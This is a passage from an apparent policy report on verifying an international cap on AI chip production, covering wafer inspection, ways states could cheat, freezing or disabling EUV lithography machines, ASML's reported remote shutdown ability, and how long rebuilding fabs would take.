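On an unfinished wafer, the most obvious difference is size. A wafer would fit about 640 phone processors of about 100 square millimetres each, compared with 63 of the large AI dies. An inspector could see this from the grid of dies without studying any circuits. At the packaging plant, an inspector could recognise an accelerator by the HBM beside the processor.

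A company that wanted to cheat could split its processor into many small dies and join them later. Inspectors would then learn much less from the grid and would have to look at the circuits themselves. Scher and colleagues point to the large blocks that multiply matrices, the main calculation in AI. Phone processors have smaller versions of these blocks, so an agreement would need a numerical limit. The connections for HBM would be another clue, since phones do not use it.

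To check a design, inspectors could take a few wafers partway through production, image their layers and compare the images with the declared layout. Doing this reliably is still a research problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists matching a scanned chip to its design description among the open technical challenges.

Chip companies would have good reason to object to inspections. A chip's layout shows how its designer achieved its performance, and a fab's process settings are among its most valuable secrets. American inspectors at SMIC, or Chinese inspectors at TSMC, could learn a lot from routine visits. Scher and Thiergart suggest leaving design checks to a small group of experts from each country, working under strict information security. Governments could also keep inspectors outside the production area and have them count what enters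 and leaves, much as the 1987 missile treaty kept inspectors out of missile plants.

How much inspectors need to know about chip designs depends on what the cap counts. A cap on all wafers requires little knowledge of the designs, while a cap on AI wafers requires the most. At plants that make HBM or package accelerators, inspectors could also count output without studying designs. This and the capacity figures make HBM and packaging the most practical places to cap production.

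### How a state or company could cheat

Chips can disappear after they leave the factory. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei got thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC by ordering through other Chinese companies. Baker proposes giving every chip an identity number, filming shipments, and having inspectors pick numbers at random and ask data centres to show them those chips.

The importance of diversion depends on the agreement's other limits. One wafer yields 44 dies of the H100's size, nearly three times the 16 that MIRI's treaty would allow outside monitored facilities. Based on Scher and colleagues' figures for 16 H100s, a cluster of 44 could reach the treaty's limit on training runs in about nine months. A few stolen wafers could therefore provide enough chips to violate the treaty, but far too few for frontier AI.

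Companies can also change a chip so that the rules no longer apply to it. Nvidia designed its H20 accelerator to stay within American export limits. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 350,000 H20s a quarter in late 2024 and early 2025, before the government restricted them too. Sometimes a company can escape the rules without changing its chip. Patel and colleagues describe how the Chinese memory maker CXMT came under American controls in 2022 and escaped them in 2023, when a new rule changed how its circuits were measured. CXMT also renamed its manufacturing process, from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm.

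An agreement would have to update its definitions quickly to keep up with new chip designs. MIRI's treaty gives its technical body emergency powers to immediately change the training limits, the permitted cluster size and the scope of restricted research. Those powers don't cover the definition of an AI chip, so a company with a new design that falls outside the definition might have some time to produce it.

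Another problem is deciding what counts as one fab. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues reported that an automated overhead track connects two of SMIC's buildings, so wafers can pass between them as if they were a single plant. The United States had put one building, which works on advanced chips, on its Entity List of organisations subject to special export restrictions. The other could still import most foreign equipment because it officially ran only older processes. Patel and colleagues assume that the two buildings share tools, which seems likely, but they don't document any restricted wafers crossing between them. They also found unlisted fabs next to listed ones elsewhere, including one across the street from an advanced chipmaker in Huawei's network.

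Under a cap, a company could start wafers in an undeclared building and send them to the declared one next door for the most difficult layers. Inspectors who counted only wafer starts in the declared building would miss them. To catch them, inspectors could treat connected and neighbouring buildings as one site and count exposures at the lithography machines as well as wafer starts. Patel and colleagues similarly conclude that people designing export controls should assume any tool inside a country can end up in any of its fabs. Unlike export controls alone, an agreement would at least give inspectors a right to enter both buildings.

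A state might also build an undeclared fab. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this infeasible today for frontier AI chips and expect it to remain so for some years. Their argument weakens as the computing power needed to break an agreement falls, because a smaller, simpler fab would then be enough.

At 22 accelerators per wafer, 100,000 accelerators need about 4,500 wafers, which a line starting 380 wafers a month could make in a year. Ten thousand accelerators need about 450 wafers. But a fab does not shrink in proportion, because even the smallest line needs at least one of almost every tool and people who know how to run them.

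Koopmanschap and Barten add that a covert fab would still be easier to find than the data centre using its chips, so they expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first. This is plausible, but they estimate detection limits only for data centres, not fabs.

To find a secret fab, Baker proposes that governments watch for construction by satellite, track equipment suppliers' sales and demand inspections of suspicious sites. Scher and Thiergart also propose tracking the specialists who know how to make advanced chips. The search cannot stop at declared sites, because Baker found that an early IAEA system built around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly missed secret ones, although other governments discovered the weapons programmes, or the countries running them gave them up, before they produced a bomb. The IAEA has investigated secret nuclear sites in four countries, and in three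 of them it learned about the sites mainly from intelligence agencies. Chip inspectors would probably also depend on intelligence agencies.

### Does counting suit AI at all?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they call it a "category error" to apply the count-and-cap methods of arms control to AI. They see AI as a general-purpose capability, and argue that countries compete over its inputs, such as computing power, talent and energy. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector taking inventory would see no difference. According to a note in the paper, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section that contains this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

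The objection is right about models, but a production cap counts chips, which are physical objects made in a small number of plants. Dodge and Hochberg themselves call hardware the most visible of AI's chokepoints. They also want strict export controls on chips and chipmaking tools, which governments can only enforce if they know where the hardware goes. Something with many uses can still be counted, as the IAEA has done for decades with uranium, which can fuel a power station or a bomb. A cap would not govern how people use the permitted chips, so an agreement would need other rules for that.

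Dodge and Hochberg's political objection is harder to answer. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while courts hold American companies to it. As evidence of weak enforcement, they cite a February 2025 case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Such smuggling moves chips between countries without adding to the world's total, so a production cap could still work, although smuggling would shift the balance between rivals. Cheating by a government inside its own fabs would be much more serious, and inspectors' ability to catch it would depend on how much access that government had accepted.

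A cap may also become harder to enforce over time. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that chokepoints in the supply chain have a half-life of five to ten years. As more countries learn to make advanced chips, inspectors would have more fabs and suppliers to monitor.

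## How can EUV machines be frozen or taken out of service?

Governments could also take EUV machines out of service, so that a state leaving the agreement would need more time to restart production than to lift a cap. They could freeze a machine, keeping it whole but idle, or decommission it by removing or destroying parts it needs to run. The delay depends mostly on which parts are missing and who can supply replacements.

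### What is inside the machine

ASML makes only about 15 percent of an EUV machine's parts itself, according to The Fab's *There Is No Plan B*, a chapter of an anonymous online book. The main parts are:

| Part | What it does | Main supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Tin-droplet source | Drops 50,000 beads of molten tin a second through a vacuum chamber | Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego |
| Drive laser | Fires the two pulses that turn each droplet into plasma | Trumpf, Germany |
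| Collector | Gathers the plasma's light and sends it into the rest of the machine | Part of Cymer's source |
| Mirrors | Carry the light to the photomask and on to the wafer | Zeiss, Germany |
| Wafer stage | Moves the wafer at high speed and holds its position to the nanometre | VDL ETG, Netherlands |
| Software | Controls the machine and corrects its errors | ASML |

The mirrors are the hardest parts to replace. Zeiss shapes them by etching away high points with charged particles, about a nanometre at a time, and had to invent the instruments that check the result. A single mirror for a High-NA machine can take months to polish. Trumpf makes the laser, which sends a weak beam through five amplifiers to strengthen it ten thousandfold. No other company can currently supply either part.

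The collector is easier to replace. Tin gradually dirties it, so fabs already change it during maintenance. The machines' software can be copied quickly, but only ASML writes it. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, the machines could not print the tiny features of advanced chips without this software.

### How many machines there are

TSMC had about 130 EUV machines in mid-2024, or 56 percent of the world's total, according to Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*. That implies about 230 worldwide. ASML's *Financial performance*, in its annual report, records 44 sales in 2024 and 48 in 2025. Adding half of the 2024 sales and all of the 2025 sales brings the fleet to about 300 at the start of 2026. Kandek (2026) gives the same total in notes on an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. The website Live in the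 Future puts the fleet at about 280 in mid-2026, which looks low. With 2026 deliveries, the total should be about 360 by the end of the year.

Tom's Hardware also estimates that TSMC had around 200 machines by September 2025. This is probably too high, because TSMC would have had to add 70 machines in a period when ASML sold fewer than 60 to all its customers. If TSMC kept its 56 percent share, it had about 170 at the start of 2026. Samsung, SK hynix, Intel and Micron have most of the others.

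ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. According to The Fab, ASML's export licence expired in 2019 after the United States pressured the Dutch government. A freeze would therefore bind only the United States and its partners, and China would have to offer something else in return, such as limits on its DUV machines.

The fleet is also growing faster than before. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 in 2026, slightly above older estimates of 50 to 60 a year. An online claim of 65 a quarter is four times too high. ASML plans to increase capacity by 30 percent for 2027, to about 85 machines, and is studying another 30 percent increase for 2028, to about 110. Analysts expect 89 deliveries in 2027, according to the Chinese news report *EUV光刻机爆发* (快科技, 2026).

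Even that will not satisfy ASML's customers, some of whom want to place orders for 2029 and 2030. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that the company is looking for ways to expand further and began building a second campus in Eindhoven in September. The longer governments wait, the more machines they would have to freeze or take out of service.

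### From machines to wafers

The number of wafers that one machine can support is:

wafers per month = (wafers per hour × working hours per month) ÷ EUV exposures per wafer

ASML rates its main model, the NXE:3800E, at 220 wafers an hour, and the High-NA EXE:5200B at 175. These ratings count a wafer each time it passes through the machine. An NXE:3800E running at its rated speed for 600 hours a month would make 132,000 wafer exposures.

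Fabs seem to get much less than this in practice. Kandek's notes estimate that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators needs about 2 million EUV exposures and 3.5 machines. If the work took a year, each machine made about 48,000 exposures a month, little more than a third of the rated number. This is partly because difficult layers need more light than the ratings assume and machines stop for maintenance.

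The lower rate fits the size of the fleet better. At that rate, the 3 nm and 5 nm wafers that Epoch AI estimates for late 2025 would have required about 125 machines. At the rated speed, they would have required only about 45, which makes it hard to explain why TSMC bought so many.

The number of exposures depends on the process. TSMC's 5 nm process uses up to 14 EUV layers and its 3 nm process more, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*. Samsung's 3 nm process has 20, and its 2 nm process about 30 percent more, according to TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024). With one exposure per layer, the formula gives:

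| Process | EUV exposures per wafer | Wafers per machine per month, rated speed | Wafers per machine per month, practical rate | Machines for a million accelerators a year, practical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | 14 | 9,400 | 3,400 | 1.1 |
| 3 nm | 20 | 6,600 | 2,400 | 1.6 |
| 2 nm | 26 | 5,100 | 1,800 | 2.1 |

The last column assumes 3,900 wafers a month, the amount calculated earlier for a million accelerators with two large dies each. The 3 nm row is the most relevant now because Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all moving their accelerators to 3 nm processes, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*.

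Two EUV machines could therefore print the processors for a million accelerators a year. Memory chips require additional EUV exposures. The gigawatt in Kandek's estimate takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 memory wafers. At 20 exposures per 3 nm wafer and 14 per 5 nm wafer, the processors account for about 1.2 million of the 2 million exposures, which leaves roughly five for each memory wafer.

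Small exceptions to a freeze would matter a great deal because so few machines are needed to make AI processors. If governments froze 90 percent of the fleet and left 36 machines running for phones and laptops, those 36 could print the processors for about 22 million accelerators a year, so inspectors would still have to check what they were printing. With one overlooked machine, a state could make about 600,000 accelerators a year if it also had the rest of a fab and enough memory and packaging.

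### Stopping deliveries

The mildest option is for ASML to stop shipping new machines. Inspectors could confirm this by counting the machines at its plants. Deliveries would also be hard to hide. According to The Fab, the first High-NA machine reached Intel's fab in Oregon in December 2023 in about 250 crates, carried by three cargo flights and twenty trucks. Inspectors would also have to count unfinished machines. If ASML kept building and storing machines, a state that left the agreement might have a stock ready to ship.

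The Dutch government could undo the halt by allowing deliveries again. A customer placing a new order would then wait 12 to 18 months, plus installation time, but one whose machine was already nearly finished at the factory would wait much less.

A halt would end the fleet's growth of more than a fifth a year, but it would not affect machines already in fabs, and their owners can increase those machines' output. In 2025 ASML upgraded many installed machines to the full speed of the NXE:3800E. If upgrades made 300 machines 10 percent faster, the gain would equal 30 new machines. TSMC doubled the number of wafers each machine handled per day between 2019 and 2023, apparently through its own improvements, according to company data in AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*. An agreement could ban ASML's upgrades, but stopping a fab's engineers from improving how they use a machine would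 be much harder.

### Sealing machines in place

Inspectors could shut EUV machines down and seal them in place, as the IAEA seals nuclear equipment. They would seal the openings for wafers and masks, the laser's beam path and the power supply, and point cameras at each machine.

Electricity use is a much better check on a single machine than on a whole fab. An EUV machine uses up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours a year, according to TechInsights' *EUV Lithography*, or about 1.2 megawatts on average. If someone switched the machine on, a meter on its supply line would show it within minutes. The meter would probably not read zero during the freeze, because the owner would want to keep some equipment running to protect the mirrors from dirt and moisture.

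A state could undo the freeze by cutting the seals. Inspectors would know almost at once, but they could not prevent it. Sealing therefore gives other governments a clear warning but adds little delay of its own.

To restart the machine, technicians would pump the chamber down to a near-perfect vacuum, melt the tin, bring the laser up to power and recalibrate the stages. They would then print test wafers, measure how well each layer lined up with the one beneath, and adjust the machine until the errors were small enough. This might take days after a short stop, but it would probably take weeks or months after several years, because pumps, gaskets and electronics age. There seems to be no public record of an EUV machine returning to work after years in storage.

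About 95 percent of the lithography systems that ASML sold over the past 30 years are still in use. They include nearly all units of the PAS 5500, a model from the early 1990s that the company intends to keep running until at least 2035. To do so, ASML has had to redesign obsolete electronics, recover old documentation and reverse-engineer components, partly because the engineers who knew the machines were retiring.

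So age alone would probably not ruin a frozen EUV machine. But the PAS 5500s were regularly used and serviced throughout, and sealed EUV machines would not be. After a freeze of ten or twenty years, a state might have trouble finding people who had run an EUV machine, or suppliers who still made the parts.

Even after an immediate restart, a fab would still have to turn wafers into finished chips, which can take up to six months according to ASML. A state could shorten this delay by storing wafers with most of their layers already printed, so inspectors should make sure that fabs finish or scrap such wafers before the freeze begins.

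### Storing key parts abroad

Removing an essential part and keeping it under guard in another country would cause a longer delay. The mirrors are the hardest part to replace, but removing them is risky. Technicians would have to open the vacuum chamber, which could let in dirt that spoils the optics, and later realign everything.

Disabling the drive laser looks more practical. It stands apart from the rest of the machine, usually on the floor below, so a crew could take out its amplifiers without touching the mirrors. Only Trumpf makes the amplifiers, and a state could not easily build its own.

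Inspectors would compare the serial numbers of the removed parts with the manufacturers' records. They would also have to find the spares, because a fab with a second set of amplifiers could use it to restart. Used parts circulate widely in this industry, and ASML reuses 90 percent of the parts that come back from fabs and from its own factory.

The parts should be stored outside the machine owner's territory under foreign guard, since a government could otherwise seize them as easily as it could cut a seal. But the host country would gain power over everyone else's chip production. Taiwan and South Korea would be reluctant to leave their lasers in China, and China might not trust storage in the United States. A neutral country with guards from both sides would be easier to accept.

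If the host returned the parts, technicians would need to refit the laser, align its beam and repeat the tests that follow a long shutdown. That would probably take a few months, including transport. If the host refused, the state would have to develop its own replacements or wait for Trumpf to build them.

### Shipping machines back

Governments could also send whole machines back to the Netherlands or to a warehouse elsewhere. Inspectors would check that each machine's place in the fab was empty and that the serial numbers in the warehouse matched. A state could not recover its machines on its own unless it seized the warehouse. The host country would hold many working EUV machines, so the warehouse would need even closer monitoring than a store of lasers.

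Intel's first High-NA machine gives an idea of the work needed to bring an EUV machine back into service. About 250 ASML engineers spent six months assembling it in Oregon, or 125 person-years. It weighed about 165 tonnes according to The Fab, or 150 tonnes according to The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips*. Standard EUV machines should take considerably less work, since this was the first delivery of a new type and ASML now sells dozens of standard machines every year.

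A fab also has to qualify a machine after assembly by showing that it prints each layer well enough for products. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel qualified certain layers on both High-NA and standard machines and got the same yields. Intel began high-volume production with High-NA machines only in July 2026, more than two and a half years after the first delivery. Most of that delay probably came from developing a new technology, so a fab that got back a familiar machine for a familiar process might need only a few months.

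Lithography machines can still work after being moved. ASML refurbishes and resells old ones, and full-year results from ASML (2026) list 27 used systems sold in 2025, compared with 300 new ones. ASML sold another 17 used systems in the first half of 2026. These totals cover all types of lithography machine, and most of the used machines were probably older DUV models, which are much simpler to move than EUV machines.

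A state that wanted AI chips would need only a few EUV machines, so the delay that matters is how long it would take to get the first few working again. That would probably take between six months and a year with ASML's help, and could take much longer without its engineers. Returning 360 machines to service would take about five and a half years at a pace of 65 installations a year.

### Destroying the mirrors

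Breaking the mirrors would decommission a machine quickly, without anyone having to move it. Inspectors could watch, so it is one of the easiest steps to confirm. They would first need to check that the mirrors were genuine, because a state might hand over rejects from Zeiss's production and hide the good ones. They could do this by comparing serial numbers with Zeiss's records and measuring how well each mirror reflects EUV light.

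The only way to restart such a machine is to fit new mirrors, align them and qualify every layer again. If Zeiss were still making mirrors, it could supply them at about the rate it now supplies them for new machines. At that rate, replacing 360 sets would take more than five years and leave none for new machines. But a single state might get its first sets within months, especially if Zeiss had finished mirrors in stock. Governments that wanted a long delay would have to destroy that stock too.

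Destroying the machines would also be more expensive to reverse than sealing them. If governments later decided that the agreement was unnecessary, they could restart sealed machines fairly cheaply. Replacing 360 destroyed machines at about 180 million euros each would cost about 65 billion euros, not counting the value of the chips that fabs could not make in the meantime.

### Closing the makers

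The strictest proposals would close the factories that make EUV machines. Governments would probably begin with four sites that have no substitute: ASML's assembly halls near Eindhoven, Zeiss's mirror factory in Oberkochen, Trumpf's laser plant in Ditzingen and Cymer's light-source factory in San Diego. The Netherlands, Germany and the United States have jurisdiction over them, so these three governments could stop EUV machine production.

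Inspectors could watch crews scrap the polishing tools, measuring instruments and test stands, and return later to check that the halls stayed empty. They could not do this across the whole supply chain. According to The Fab, ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, roughly 200 of them critical sole sources. Many of these companies also serve other industries. Trumpf, for example, has long made lasers for cutting and welding metal.

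Removing the EUV business without damaging the rest of chipmaking would be hard. ASML also makes immersion DUV machines, with the capacity to build around 130 in 2026, and DUV machines of all kinds print most of the layers in the world's chips. Cymer has made light sources for DUV machines for decades. If these companies closed completely, fabs that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances would gradually run short of spare parts and service. If only their EUV lines closed, many of the people who know how to build EUV machines would still be working nearby on similar equipment.

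A state that wanted to undo this step would start with those people and any surviving design files, and no inspector could confirm that every copy of the files was gone. But the state would have to rebuild the toolmaking industry before it could restart any machine, which would take far longer than bringing one back from storage.

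## Can ASML or TSMC disable EUV machines remotely?

ASML can probably stop its EUV machines from outside a fab, but neither the company nor the Dutch government has confirmed it. The claim comes from anonymous sources who told Bloomberg in 2024 how ASML could respond to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Enforcing an AI agreement this way would be harder, because a state leaving the agreement, unlike the owner of an invaded fab, would want the machines to keep running and could prepare for the shutdown command in advance.

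### What Bloomberg reported

The report appeared in May 2024, and the full text is on the South African site TechCentral. Two people told Bloomberg that American officials had privately raised the danger of a Chinese attack with Dutch and Taiwanese officials. Two others said that the Dutch government had met ASML to discuss the threat, and that ASML had assured officials it could disable the machines remotely. They also said that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion to assess the risks.

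The reported ability covers ASML's EUV machines, which need regular servicing and updates. The sources said that, as part of that work, ASML can remotely force a shut-off that would act as a "kill switch". The report gives no further technical detail, such as whether the command travels over a live connection, whether ASML has to install something first, or whether the machine can be restarted afterwards.

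ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments did not reply.

The report opens by saying that both companies can disable the machines, but its details concern ASML. On TSMC, it only quotes Mark Liu, the chairman at the time, who had told CNN that a military invasion would make the company's factory "non-operable". TSMC's staff run its machines and can turn them off, but that would be of little use against a government that controlled TSMC.

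Some retellings made the story sound more certain than it was. DatacenterDynamics' *ASML adds remote kill switch to TSMC's EUV machines* said that ASML had installed a switch and run the simulations itself. TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) more cautiously called it uncertain whether ASML could disable the machines remotely at all.

### What ASML and governments have said since

Two days after the report, Taiwan's technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, gave the nearest thing to an official confirmation. "It can be done," he said, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), but he went on to explain this in terms of online machinery in any industry. Baazil and Koc (2025), two of the Bloomberg reporters, write in *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld*, their Dutch book about ASML, that a Taiwanese minister confirmed the switch. If they mean Wu's remark, that seems too strong, because he was describing what is possible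 with networked machines in general, not a feature of ASML's machines.

The book also repeats that ASML employees told Dutch officials about the ability to disable machines remotely. In November 2025, ASML responded to a new Dutch book, almost certainly this one, in its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025). ASML called statements in the book "highly inaccurate" and rejected any suggestion that it had offered to act on a government's behalf. It neither confirmed nor denied that it can disable machines remotely.

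ASML has been much more open about monitoring. In 2026 the Trump administration suspected that an EUV machine had reached China, and ASML circulated a document in Washington to show that none had. According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use and 26 that its customers no longer run, and said it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity". ASML's chief executive had already said in TechCrunch's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet* that the company tracks every machine in use.

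The machines therefore have some kind of data link to ASML. This makes a remote stop plausible but doesn't prove that ASML can do it, since a link can send out readings without accepting commands.

The Dutch government is unlikely to settle the matter. When a member of parliament asked about the American suspicions, the trade minister replied that the cabinet does not publicly discuss its contacts with individual companies or other countries (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*).

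### Commands, software and service

People use "kill switch" for several kinds of leverage that work at very different speeds:

| Measure | How fast it would act | How a fab might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a command that stops the machine | Within minutes over a live link, otherwise at the next update | Cut the link or alter the software |
| Withholding software updates or licences | On the expiry date if the software has one, otherwise slowly | Keep running the old version |
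| Withdrawing engineers and spare parts | As parts fail or wear out | Use stored parts, strip other machines and train local staff |

A stop command is the fastest way to disable the machines, but it may depend on the fab's cooperation. *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024), a Register article, describes the shutdown as part of a software update that ASML applies during maintenance. If so, ASML would have to install the code before a crisis or wait for the next update, which a suspicious owner could refuse.

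Withholding updates would not by itself stop a machine, because the installed software would keep working until a fault or a new part required a different version. But Cursor's *Kill switches*, an article in the magazine of Eindhoven University of Technology, describes how a manufacturer could build in a clock that shuts a device down after a set period. There seems to be no public evidence that ASML's software expires in this way.

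The Dutch government could also refuse export licences, which spare parts can need. *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (Klever, 2024) includes a question to the trade minister about whether the government planned to stop renewing these licences for machines already in China. Refusing a licence would not immediately disable a machine, but it would keep replacement parts from reaching the fab.

Withdrawing service is the best-supported of these measures, because nobody disputes that EUV machines need constant maintenance. Bloomberg's sources said that the machines "quickly stop working" without ASML's spare parts. Frans-Paul van der Putten, a China analyst at the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, says much the same in IO+'s *How power politics and morality issues invaded ASML's boardroom* (2024), and the article concludes that ASML would not need a stop button. Neither source says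 how many days or months the machines would keep running, and no test of an unserviced EUV machine seems to be public.

How long a machine would keep running would depend on who was running it. TSMC already does some routine maintenance under a joint service contract, so its engineers could probably keep a machine going for longer than an occupying army could. It would also depend on how many other machines a state was willing to strip for parts. Taiwan has more than a hundred, according to Baazil and Koc. A state that controlled them could run five, which would be enough to print the processors for about 3 million accelerators a year, and use the rest for parts.

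If each running machine wears out one set of replaceable parts a year, and the parts in the idle machines are already half worn, the 95 idle machines would keep the five going for about nine and a half years. If a set lasted only a month, that would fall to about nine and a half months. Both wear rates are invented, and a single fault that only ASML's engineers could diagnose might end production sooner. Still, a small AI programme might keep running for a long time after a withdrawal that would cripple a large commercial fab.

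Withdrawing ASML's service could also help a rival copy its machines. *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein (2026), makes this argument about China's roughly 350 immersion DUV machines, which ASML would have to stop servicing under a bill before the US Congress. A Chinese toolmaker could take over the maintenance, copy the machines part by part and collect operating data that even the fabs cannot see today. EUV machines would be harder to copy, but a state that lost ASML's service would have a strong reason to try.

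### Who would give the order?

In written replies to the Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur (2025), ASML said that national security is a responsibility of governments and that the Dutch government determines what ASML may export. ASML would therefore presumably stop a machine on the Dutch government's order rather than decide to do so alone.

Dutch export rules give the government control over equipment, components and technology, the foreign ministry told Reuters (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). That covers many of the parts a fab would need. It is less clear whether the rules would allow a minister to make ASML shut down a customer's working machine in another country. An agreement would probably need a new law specifying who could give the order, what evidence they would need, and who would compensate the customer if that evidence turned out to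 be wrong.

The switch's usefulness depends heavily on which state leaves the agreement. China has no EUV machines, so the switch could not stop its fabs. Taiwan and South Korea have many, and the Netherlands might be willing to act against them if the United States agreed. The United States is the hardest case, because the Dutch government would have to shut down fabs belonging to its most powerful ally, which also hosts the factory that makes ASML's light sources. According to TechCentral, American officials asked ASML to cancel some shipments to China before a Dutch ban took effect. A US government that had just left the agreement could press at least as hard to keep its own machines running.

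### Could a fab cut the connection first?

A state planning to leave could disconnect its machines the day before, and they could then no longer receive a shutdown command. ASML says it would notice the lost connection, so disconnecting would reveal the state's plan.

Disconnecting a machine from the network may not rule out a remote shutdown, as a dispute over Chinese-made buses shows. Their maker, Yutong, can disable them with a software update. The Norwegian bus company Ruter found a SIM card in each bus and proposed removing it. Researchers in Eindhoven told Cursor that even then, the chips are so complex that nobody could be fully certain no other switch remained. A fab's operators would have the same doubt after disconnecting their EUV machines. That might deter a cautious government but would probably not stop a determined one.

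ASML could instead design each machine to run only while it held a valid permit, for example one that lasted 30 days and carried a digital signature that the fab could not forge. A state that cut the connection would then have at most 30 days of production unless it replaced the computer that checks the permit or changed the software to skip the check. The fab's engineers would have unlimited physical access to the machine while they tried. How long they would need is unknown and would depend on how deeply ASML had built the check into the machine's controls.

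Expiring permits would also create new risks. A failed server or a lost key could stop chip production around the world, and a hacker who broke into the system could stop it deliberately. Fabs would want long permits to protect themselves from accidents, but enforcing an agreement would require short ones.

### Sharing control of the switch

Whoever can stop the machines can probably also restart them. If the Netherlands alone controlled the shutdown, it could stop the machines to satisfy an agreement and later restart an ally's. China would have little reason to trust that arrangement, since the Netherlands is a military ally of the United States. The machines' owners would also object. When the transport company Transdev learned of the concern about Yutong's buses, it said it had agreed with Yutong that such systems were not permitted.

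Senior Trump administration officials said anonymously that they thought ASML was not acting in good faith about its exports to China, according to TechSpot, but they provided no documents to support this.

Governments could share control of the stop command. For example, the Netherlands, the United States, China and two neutral states could each hold a key, and a stop command could require any three of the five signatures. A state that left the agreement could not block the command even with one ally, and no two governments could shut down the world's fabs by themselves. A restart could require four signatures, so that any two holders could prevent it.

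Some signing arrangements would fail at once. If the United States and China both had to sign a stop command, the one leaving the agreement would refuse. If both had to sign every new permit, each could stop the fleet at any time, and China could do so in a trade dispute without losing any EUV machines. The United States would be unlikely to accept that unless it gained similar power over Chinese fabs. If any three of five holders could sign, the choice of neutral states would decide most disputes, so negotiators would probably fight hardest over those two seats.

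Shared keys would not remove the need to trust ASML, which writes the software that checks them. The company could leave a way around the check, or a government could force it to. Experts from every side would have to inspect the code and confirm that the machines were running the inspected version. ASML would resist showing its most valuable software to foreign governments, and inspection could not completely rule out a hidden override in the hardware.

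### What a remote stop would gain

A stop command would leave the machine's mirrors, laser and other hardware intact, so a state would only have to defeat the software to restart it, which could take days or much longer. Withdrawing service at the same time would lengthen the delay, because engineers who got past the software would still need parts.

Governments preparing for an invasion of Taiwan seem to be considering measures besides the remote shutdown command. Baazil and Koc report plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers, and say that ideas for blowing up its fabs circulated in the Pentagon. In an invasion, a remote shutdown would halt the machines within minutes, and TSMC's staff could remove or wreck the important parts while they still held the building.

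A state that left an AI agreement would probably expel the inspectors first, so nobody would be there to do physical work on the machines. A remote stop would therefore mainly buy time, which the other parties could use to negotiate, impose sanctions or threaten force. It would delay rebuilding only until the state got past the software, and there is no public evidence for estimating how long that would take. A dependable delay would require removing the essential parts beforehand, while inspectors still had access.

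## How long does it take to rebuild a fab and its tools?

A state with an experienced chipmaker and an empty site would probably need three to six years to make advanced chips in volume. If its fab and tools were still in place, it might need less than a year. If nobody could make EUV machines any more, it would probably need at least five years, and well over ten if the engineers and designs were gone too. Companies have built hundreds of fabs, so construction times are well documented, but nobody has had to rebuild the toolmaking industry.

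### How long new fabs have taken

TSMC's first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, took about three and a half years from the start of construction to commercial production, or four and a half from its announcement. TSMC announced the fab in May 2020, according to its page on the project. Construction began in April 2021, according to the industry website SemiWiki, and commercial production in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to the news site Focus Taiwan. TSMC had aimed to start production in the first quarter of 2024, as MacRumors' *Apple's Chip Partner TSMC to Begin Mass Production of 5nm Chips* (2021) reported. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan* (2024) attributes the delay to labour issues. TSMC reached an agreement with the construction unions in late 2023.

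The second Arizona fab, for 3 nm chips, is taking longer. TSMC (2022) announced in December 2022 that construction had started and production would begin in 2026. Workers raised the last steel beam in February 2024, according to GPEC's *TSMC Arizona achieves ‘topping’ milestone on second fab* (2024), and finished the structure in 2025. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first tools were due in the fourth quarter of 2026. TSMC now plans volume production for the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). That would be four and a half to five years after construction began.

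At least nine months of that time passed between the completion of the structure and the arrival of the tools. Some of those months were probably spent fitting out the clean room, the dust-free space where the tools stand. But TSMC had also delayed the production date, which a government in a hurry would not do. The second fab's timeline is therefore a poor guide to how fast a determined state could build.

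*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has the broadest comparison, covering about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. These fabs took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan had the shortest average at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620 and Taiwan at 654. The average was 701 days in China and 736 in the Americas.

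The gap in construction time between the United States and East Asia has grown. American fabs took an average of 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s. Taiwan averaged 642 days in the 2010s, and China 675. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports a larger gap, with construction taking twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan. The first Arizona fab also took about twice as long as the Taiwanese average, although that average includes many simpler plants.

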